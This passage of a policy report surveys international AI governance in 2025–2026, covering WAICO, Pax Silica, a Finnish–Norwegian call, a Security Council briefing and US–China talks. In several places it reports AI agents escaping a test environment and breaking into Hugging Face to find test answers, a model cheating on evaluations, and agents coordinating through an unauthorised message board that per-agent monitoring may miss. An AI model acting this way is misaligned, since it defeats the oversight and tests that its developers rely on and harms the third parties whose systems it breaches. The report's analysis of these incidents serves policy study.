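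American opposition has been firm but not total. Under President Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on safe AI in March 2024. Under President Trump, it let resolution 79/325 pass, voted against the Panel's members six months later, sent an adviser to Geneva in July, and was due to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown in November. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues consulted agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum. They expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

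A majority in the Assembly can assess published science or train officials without the United States. It cannot give UN experts access to models in San Francisco, and the UN would be a poor place to circulate a secret list of software flaws. The UN could still help with warnings that are safe to share widely. If a safety institute found that a freely available model could disable hospital systems, the UN could pass the warning to governments that belong to no other network. It would need a mandate and a list of contacts to do this, and most low-income countries do not yet have a team to respond.

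## From 2025: groupings led by China, the United States and middle powers

While UN members were setting up a forum for all countries, China and the United States each gathered their own partners. China proposed a treaty organisation for AI, and the United States began a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Finland and Norway, which depend on other countries for frontier AI, later brought together about 20 governments to call for stricter control of it.

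### A treaty organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at China's annual AI conference on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Li warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings.

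Negotiators turned the speech into a treaty in less than a year, and representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia sent ministers to sign, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

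UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) slightly overstates the novelty, because governments have worked together in the Global Partnership on AI since 2020. Unlike the partnership, however, WAICO has its own founding treaty.

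China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. China was the first founding member to ratify it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO then needed two more.

The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) goes through the treaty article by article. WAICO's four purposes are to develop AI that serves people everywhere, widen cooperation on fair terms, make the technology easier for poorer countries to obtain, and address risks together. Its more practical functions are to train people, match members that need AI with members that can supply it, coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, and support open-source development.

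A Council of all WAICO members will take decisions, supported by a Secretariat. The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founders ratify, at least 26 would have to attend. If 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes would be enough. No member, including China, has a veto, so WAICO could act in cases where the G20 or the weapons convention would be deadlocked.

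Members will pay according to a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help fund the body that coordinates standards for the developer's products.

One of WAICO's four purposes includes promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", but none of its listed functions is devoted to security, and none involves testing models, passing on alerts about stolen weights or inspecting developers. Like the UN's Panel and Dialogue, WAICO covers only civilian AI.

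Its work on standards comes closest. Members could agree, for example, on how to test whether a freely available model helps with cyberattacks. China's participation would make such an agreement more useful, because Chinese developers release some of the strongest of these models. Tanner and colleagues also mention a Chinese action plan, released at the July conference, that includes security governance as one of its eight areas.

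### China's case and its critics

China presents WAICO mainly as a service to developing countries. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building in the global South, according to Xinhua. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the project as a response to those countries' call to close the digital divide. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it.

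Togo and Laos are not members of the G7, the OECD or the network of safety institutes, but each would have a vote equal to China's in WAICO. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution.

The main criticism is that the members have promised each other very little. Magliveras points out that the treaty leaves the financial rules and the powers of the Council's chair to be decided later. The low ratification threshold causes another problem. If only three states had joined when WAICO started work, two would form a quorum, and Magliveras warns that a single vote in favour could then carry a decision. That would require the other state to abstain, so it is an extreme case. A more likely problem is that China and a few early members will write the rules of procedure before the others join.

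Magliveras also considers a more ambitious outcome, in which WAICO adopts binding rules and the UN has to take them into account because it has none of its own. This seems a long way off. Governments signed up for access to technology, and many might lose interest if membership began to restrict what they could do with it.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had made a similar case in July 2025, three weeks before Li's speech. In a statement on the global governance of AI, its leaders called for a central role for the UN, respect for national sovereignty, and fair access for developing countries. Magliveras cites a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of this work, and at least six BRICS members (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa) have signed the WAICO treaty. WAICO's Secretariat could train officials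 and maintain a standard, which BRICS has no permanent staff to do.

### Pax Silica: securing the hardware

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. Its founding declaration is non-binding and encourages partners to work together on the "strategic stacks" of the technology supply chain.

Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Five of the new partners were Latin American countries (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina), and the others were the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than 12 affiliate countries took part. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity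 Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI.

Unlike most of the forums discussed so far, Pax Silica has money for projects. On 1 July the State Department invited applications to the Pax Fund, which uses money Congress provided under the CHIPS Act, a law to support the semiconductor industry. The department expects to give three projects between $1 million and $50 million each. It plans a platform that records where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from, so that trusted shipments can clear customs faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and other partners may follow if it works.

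A reliable supply of chips lets companies build frontier models, but it does not make those models less dangerous. A model may still help someone break into a hospital's network, for example. Pax Silica's known projects do not include testing models or sharing warnings about them.

At the June summit, the 35 governments endorsed the opportunities of AI while the United States was still barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Belonging to an American supply-chain partnership did not protect an ally from losing access.

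Records of where chips go could still help with one security task, verifying limits on large training runs, because verifiers need to know where the chips are. Pax Silica includes the Netherlands and has loose ties to Taiwan, so it is a useful starting point for tracking hardware. But the platform's purpose is to speed up trade, and China would hardly accept limits that only American partners could check. A credible scheme would also have to cover chips made in China and data centres in the United States.

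### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued an appeal titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They acknowledge that AI can improve lives and strengthen economies, but warn of serious risks to safety and security, pointing to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

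In one such case in July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they broke out of the test environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) adds that the evaluation group METR had found in June that one of these models cheated too much for its abilities to be measured reliably.

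Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch, according to the Finnish announcement, Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Finland's prime minister and the leaders of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count a day later at 21 countries and the European Commission.

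The leaders want mandatory testing of frontier models, shared reporting of incidents and possibly an international institution to oversee the models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes this institution as a UN-backed body that would set safety standards. These requests address AI security much more directly than WAICO's functions or Pax Silica's projects do.

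However, the leaders named above have little power to carry them out, because no leading frontier developer is based in their countries. Finland, for example, can require tests before a model is sold there, but it cannot send inspectors to a laboratory in San Francisco. The Commission's support matters more, because the EU's AI Act already allows it to demand access to general-purpose models.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was pleased with leaders' appeals at the UN that week but wanted practical solutions to follow (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Some followed on 9 November, when Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris declaration alongside ten companies. The signatories promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige 2026). The companies also promised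 shutdown mechanisms.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism is fair, since the September call was for mandatory tests and the November text relies on promises. Still, it took the three governments only seven weeks to move from an appeal among politicians to a text that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed.

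### Could middle powers build their own model?

Some researchers want mid-sized economies to go further and develop a frontier model together, and events in June 2026 gave them a strong argument. On 2 June Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cyber security agency and NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. Ten days later the American ban on foreign access, described in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, cut them off until July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that Europe gets its strongest cyber defence from a private company and that a foreign government can take it away.

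One proposal is for a partnership of "bridge powers" that pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build an AI model. It is presented as an alternative to two bad options. A country such as Sweden can rely on foreign models and accept this dependence, or it can limit its use of AI and fall behind. In the partnership, Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while a partner with larger data centres provides more of the chips. Members would have guaranteed access to the model and a say in how it is trained and controlled.

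*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) is fairly optimistic about resources. It estimates that Europe and other bridge powers could probably assemble enough computing power for a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure needs some caution because it would include a Canadian who has spent ten years at a laboratory in California. The blueprint relies on "an inspiring vision" to bring such people home, but they would probably want competitive pay as well.

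Computing power is the harder part. Europe has about a tenth as much operational AI computing power as the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to remain through 2030. A newer method, distributed training, lets data centres in different countries train the same model, so no single site needs all the chips and electricity. But it does not increase the total number of chips, and nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising techniques at the scale of the largest models.

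France, Germany and the European Commission have already announced a similar plan, the Frontier AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory due to start in early 2026. *Frontier AI initiative*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), supports the plan and suggests bringing in Canadian, Swiss and British partners. It adds that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by about 3.5 each year. If a model costs $1 billion today, its equivalent in two years would cost more than $12 billion, so the founders cannot spend long arguing about each country's share. CFG recommends moving away from decisions by consensus for a similar reason.

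Such a model would have mixed effects on security. European agencies could use it to find flaws in hospital software without asking the US government, and their staff would learn first-hand how to test and control a frontier system. A laboratory owned by several democracies might also be under less pressure to release models early, although Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that such a laboratory would not automatically be careful.

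But it would also create another set of weights to steal. If the partners train the model across several countries, copies of the weights may be stored in several data centres, and a thief would only need to get into the least protected one. The partners would therefore have to adopt shared security rules before they share chips.

A cheaper response would be to agree on access in advance. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a dedicated transatlantic forum where governments and regulators could settle disputes over frontier models, and predicts that without one, similar conflicts will arise with each new generation of models. The forum could at least set a notice period before the United States cuts off an ally, though only if the US administration were willing to accept one.

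### Overlapping memberships

The three groupings have different aims, and none of them includes both the United States and China.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | Finnish–Norwegian call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 38 founding members | 24 signatories | 21 countries and the European Commission |
| Examples | China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya | United States, Germany, Netherlands, EU | Finland, Norway, Denmark, Netherlands |
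| Legal form | Treaty, awaiting ratifications | Non-binding declaration | Joint appeal |
| Main aim | Access to AI, training and standards | Supply of chips and minerals | Control of frontier models |

However, countries can take part in more than one grouping. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO treaty three weeks later. The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica and supports the Finnish–Norwegian call. Kenya is a founding member of both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. Georgia and Serbia have also signed the WAICO treaty and belong to the Council of Europe.

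For now, double membership causes few difficulties because the commitments are light. That could change if the United States required partners in its shipping platform to stop advanced chips from reaching China or Russia. Kazakhstan would then have to reconcile that requirement with its membership in WAICO, which promises members a "non-discriminatory environment" and a way to match buyers with suppliers.

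Countries that belong to several groupings could help with security. Kenya, for example, could bring the safety institutes' published testing guidance to WAICO, most of whose members had no part in writing it. WAICO could also train people in low-income countries to respond to cyberattacks, a skill those countries badly need. Neither activity would require the United States and China to trust each other.

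Sensitive information, such as lists of unpatched software flaws, will probably stay with the cyber agencies that already share secrets. WAICO's members include Russia and Iran, so the British or American government would not send it such a list. Pax Silica is also poorly suited, because its members joined to trade in chips and minerals, and many have no agency with experience of frontier models.

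The groupings could do harm if each wrote its own definitions. Suppose an AI agent disrupts ports in Tanzania and Germany in the same week. If Tanzania follows a WAICO definition of a serious incident and Germany follows the OECD's, investigators may take longer to notice that the two cases are connected. A small ministry might also have to send the same few officials to three sets of meetings.

This is avoidable, because the WAICO treaty provides for cooperation with other international organisations and for compatible rules. Its Council could adopt the OECD's incident definitions. If China objects to using a text from an organisation it does not belong to, the joint ISO and IEC committee could turn the definitions into a standard, with both Chinese and American experts taking part.

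## September 2026: the Security Council takes up frontier AI

On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister told reporters in New York that an AI agent from OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics. The UN Security Council met the same day to discuss frontier AI. The Council can bind every UN member and, unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, can also address military AI. But five of its 15 members, including the United States and China, have a veto.

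### Two break-ins

Delegates were also thinking about the July case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites a brief that the UN's Panel published as the General Assembly opened. The brief describes a swarm of agents that coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Coordination probably makes an escape harder to catch, because a company that watches each agent separately may miss a plan divided among many.

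Neither case seems to have reached an international forum as a warning at the time. The Panel's brief came about two months after the July breach, as an analysis rather than an alert. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes and to the network of safety institutes, so it has better contacts than most countries. If agents had also entered a health database in Peru, Peru's government would have had no obvious place to ask except OpenAI.

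The Australian case would also be hard to classify under the OECD's definitions. If an agent reads health statistics without changing them, the event might count as an incident or only as a hazard, depending on whether the access broke privacy law.

### What France wanted from the Council

France held the Council's monthly rotating presidency in September. A French diplomatic source announced the meeting on 14 September, as concern grew about the most advanced systems, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). France had therefore planned the meeting before the Australian disclosure.

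France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, so the technology falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The argument is strong for biological and chemical weapons, which the Council has dealt with for decades, but weaker for an AI agent that escapes by accident, because no government or armed group has attacked anyone. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report from the Center on International Cooperation published two weeks before the meeting, explains that the Council's methods suit identifiable actors whose conduct can be attributed to them. With AI, the actor may be a private company, or software whose workings outsiders can't observe.

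Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the meeting. Four people from outside government briefed the Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their proposals:

| Briefer | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism, and agreements that promote AI which is safe by design |
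| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans that every country can support, ways to verify them, common tests, and notification of incidents that matter for global security |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents, including mandatory sharing of agents' full activity records |

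All four wanted better incident reporting. The proposal from Delangue, who ran the company that the agents had attacked, went furthest. A full record shows each step an agent took, so defenders elsewhere could look for the same behaviour in their own systems, but it could also teach attackers how to repeat the break-in. A sensible rule would probably give cyber agencies the complete record first and publish a version without the dangerous details.

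The briefers disagreed about openness. Delangue warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and recommended open-source tools to counter it. Amodei, whose company had restricted access to its strongest models in April, was more concerned about misuse and loss of control, and told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. A government deciding whether to allow free downloads of a dangerous model would have received conflicting advice.

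Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. The July test would be hard to defend by that standard. He also told members that decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. This is unusual for a chief executive to tell the Council, though OpenAI gives up little by saying so as long as governments can't agree on what to decide.

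*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI. In July he had declined to recommend an international testing body because recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. A scientist with an official position can also hold personal views, but a government that dislikes licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the Panel's findings.

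### Where the members stood

According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barrot urged governments to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the task to regulating atomic energy. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to be better prepared for AI accidents. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Miliband also promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. That would reverse the approach of the current American G20 presidency, though the United States could still block it.

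The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke for the United States. He said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. At the Council's debate a year earlier, Kratsios had described an ambition to make American AI the global benchmark, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

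The United States objects mainly to supranational institutions. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the administration was very sceptical of such bodies but was talking to allies about coordinated responses to some national security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Washington might therefore accept a duty to warn other countries about a stolen model, but it would not accept a UN agency that licenses models. France's proposal for a global mechanism combined the two kinds of cooperation, which made it easy for Kratsios to criticise.

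China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. China had taken a similar position at earlier meetings. In December 2024 Fu told the Council that AI should not benefit only a small group of people, and he opposed discriminatory barriers (Zhang, *China's envoy*, 2024). A vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said in September 2025 that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). China is thus more open in principle than the United States to global rules, but it wants those rules to protect access to technology, which American export controls restrict.

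Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, agreed that people must keep control of AI but said each state should decide how. He wanted international dialogue to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. That would leave Altman and Amodei with no formal role, although their staff know the most about the models. Russia and the United States disagree on most subjects before the Council, but on 23 September both opposed giving an international body authority over AI.

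A briefing does not require an agreed outcome, and the reports of this one mention neither a resolution nor a statement by the Council.

### Three years of meetings

The Council had discussed AI several times before, mostly in broader terms. At its first meeting on AI, China warned against letting it become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor people (Reuters, *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*, 2023).

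| Date | Who called it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
| December 2024 | United States | High-level briefing on AI |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate on AI and international peace and security |
| September 2026 | France | Risks from frontier AI, including loss of control |

The United States called the Security Council's second meeting on AI in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Secretary-General António Guterres asked there for international guardrails (Global Issues, *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*, 2024). By the third meeting, members were divided over whether governance should be central or national (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*).

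The Council has also held informal meetings on disinformation, peacekeeping and, on 2 September 2026, practical uses of AI in preventing conflict. It has produced little formal output. In October 2024 it adopted a statement, drafted by Switzerland, in which it promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. Such statements need the agreement of all 15 members and are not binding. On 31 December 2025 only four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

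Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) explains part of the reluctance. Some members think the Council has to follow developments in technology to prevent threats. Others prefer the General Assembly and specialist forums, partly to avoid duplication. Russia did not want to pre-empt the talks on autonomous weapons. The concern about duplication is reasonable, although those talks have since postponed their main decision to 2028.

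On 11 September 2026 the Council was due to adopt its first statement on terrorism in five years. The talks were reportedly tense, partly because of new wording on technology (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)), even though all 15 governments oppose terrorist attacks. Wording on the conduct of American and Chinese companies would surely be harder to agree on.

### What the Charter allows

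The UN Charter gives the Council much stronger tools than statements. A decision on substance needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

| Power | Example for AI | Does the veto apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting | France's briefing | No |
| Investigate (Article 34) | Send experts to find out how an agent entered a government database | Yes |
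| Demand action (Article 40) | Tell a government to make a developer stop a dangerous test | Yes |
| Impose sanctions (Article 41) | Freeze the assets of a group that runs a stolen model | Yes |
| Create a body (Article 29) | Set up a committee to collect incident reports | In practice, if the body has powers over states |

To impose sanctions, the Council must first find under Article 39 that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then also authorise military force under Article 42. *Aware but Unwired* describes the application of Article 39 to AI as underdeveloped. But the Council has interpreted "threat" broadly before. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though no one had caused the outbreak on purpose. It could treat an escaped AI system the same way.

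The veto is the larger obstacle. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so a serious accident will probably begin in one of them or involve one of their companies. If an American company's AI agent disabled hospitals in Australia and the United States refused to share the agent's records, it could also veto an investigation. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council tries to settle it peacefully, but members rarely apply this rule, and the United States could argue that the dispute was between Australia and the company.

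A veto brings some political pressure. Under a standing arrangement since 2022, the General Assembly debates any veto soon afterward, so Washington would have to explain itself in public, though it would still not have to hand over the records.

The Council has the same problem with military AI. Borenstein and Peltz cite Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan, who said that in August a Russian drone, apparently using AI, chose a target by itself and killed three Ukrainians. The Council can discuss such an attack, but Russia could veto any measure against its own weapons.

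The Council would be most useful when the danger comes from neither the United States nor China. If an armed group ran a stolen copy of a frontier model from a third country, both powers might be targets, and neither would have much reason to protect the group. The Council could then require every state to cut off the group's money and computing services. Few other forums could do this, since most cannot bind the country where the servers are.

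### Resolution 1540 as a precedent

The Council has already written general rules for a dangerous technology. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, amid fears that terrorists might obtain them. Only seven months later, in April 2004, it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which binds all UN members without ratification.

The resolution works through national law. States may not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and each state must prohibit such actors from making, acquiring or using them. Each state must also account for sensitive materials, guard them, and control its borders and exports. Governments report on their laws to a committee of the Council's members. The committee reviews the reports with the help of experts and matches states that need assistance with others that can provide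 it. It does not inspect sites or punish anyone.

A similar resolution on AI could work like this:

1. Each state makes it a crime to steal or trade the weights of frontier models, or to use AI to prepare an attack with a biological or chemical weapon.
2. Each state requires companies on its territory to protect the weights of models above an agreed level of ability.
3. A state that learns of a theft or an escape warns the countries at risk.
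4. Governments report their laws to a committee, which finds help for those that lack experts.

The third step has no equivalent in resolution 1540, but it would meet the request that all four briefers made in some form. The second step could help against theft because computing companies can build data centres in countries with weak rules, and those countries would have to change their laws even if they had never joined an AI forum.

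Resolution 1540 is a limited precedent. It defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without the lawful authority of any state. OpenAI operates legally in the United States, so a close copy of the resolution would cover a thief who stole its model but place no direct limit on the company. The five permanent members also gave up little in 2004, since they kept their own nuclear weapons and restricted people they all feared. Protecting model weights would suit them for the same reason, but stopping a dangerous training run would not.

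Part of the ban already exists, because anyone who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help violates the laws that resolution 1540 requires states to pass. The narrow agreement that Amodei proposed would therefore add most if it also obliged developers to test their models and block requests for help making such weapons.

Many governments resented the method, and some, including India and Pakistan, questioned whether 15 countries should legislate for everyone else. Compliance has been uneven, mostly because poorer states lack staff and money. An AI resolution would face both problems, and complaints about legitimacy might be louder now that most countries have a place in the Dialogue.

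*Aware but Unwired* concludes that the permanent members are too divided to create a new body or agenda item, and recommends regular briefings and better use of existing experts. As a modest step, the Council could ask the 1540 committee to study how AI changes the risk of biological and chemical attacks. The committee's mandate runs until 2032, and Fu called non-proliferation a global challenge at a March briefing on its work (Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026)). The United States might accept this more easily than a new body, because it already sits on the committee, which works by consensus.

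### A deadline at the end of 2026

A year before the French briefing, scientists, former leaders and AI developers had signed a more ambitious proposal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree on international prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its lead organisers are Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories at the call's launch in September 2025. By July 2026, more than 300 people and over 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch.

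The call gives examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. In early December 2026, governments have no general agreement, and progress on the examples varies:

| Possible red line | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | The United States and China have agreed on the principle of human control, but no treaty exists |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | The expert group in Geneva reports in 2028, and the legal status of its text is undecided |
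| Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO's members adopted a non-binding text in 2021 |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | No agreement among the main powers |

Most of this progress came before the call, so the campaign has changed the discussion more than the rules so far. Transformer expected this, mainly because of American opposition. The 15-month deadline also left very little time to reach an agreement with enforcement.

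The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they cover only the few dangers that even rivals want to avoid. This is convincing for uses of AI that a government can forbid its forces from pursuing, such as launching a nuclear weapon, but less so for the behaviour of AI systems themselves. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, and a ban alone would hardly have stopped them. A red line on behaviour needs tests that detect the behaviour before release, and outsiders who can check that a company ran them.

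Such checks would need American and Chinese consent, which the Council cannot compel. The two governments made their one relevant commitment, on nuclear weapons, in direct talks.

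## Autumn 2026: direct talks between the United States and China

The nuclear commitment dates from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva that May for their first government talks on AI. The next official round came only in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. By early December they had not publicly explained how it would work.

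### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the Geneva talks modest. The two delegations came for different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

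In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says instead that the channel was run by generalists from the White House and the State Department, who could neither test frontier models nor decide what happened to them. That left no permanent agency with a stake in continuing the talks, which helps explain why they ended with the Biden administration.

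The Lima statement was easier to reach. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government had its own reasons to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, so diplomats only had to settle when and how to announce it. The statement still has some value, because a general who knows the other side's policy has less reason to fear an automated launch. But neither side can check whether the other follows it.

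### From Mythos to a state visit

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 revived interest in official talks. No Chinese institution received access, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. China therefore could not examine an American model that could find flaws in Chinese software.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep certain AI models away from non-state actors. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. Washington did not issue its own statement at first, which the Asia Society took as an early sign that Washington was less ready for the talks than Beijing.

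Expectations for the talks were low. In July the analyst Paul Triolo told Reuters that the two countries might use a first meeting to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit and discussed trade as well as AI. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

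Both sides sounded pleased with the talks. Bessent called them "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid and constructive. 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 21 September that the two sides had agreed on a hotline or "incident line" and senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. The officials hoped to reach a common view of major risks such as runaway AI agents, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

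The leaders' public remarks that week were harder to reconcile. According to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Trump posted on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The visit ended on 25 September with an agreement to hold a regular dialogue and create the incident channel. Four days later, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies. He could hold this view and still support the channel, because a channel for incident alerts doesn't limit what companies build. But the officials who have to set it up might reasonably wonder how much he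 wants it.

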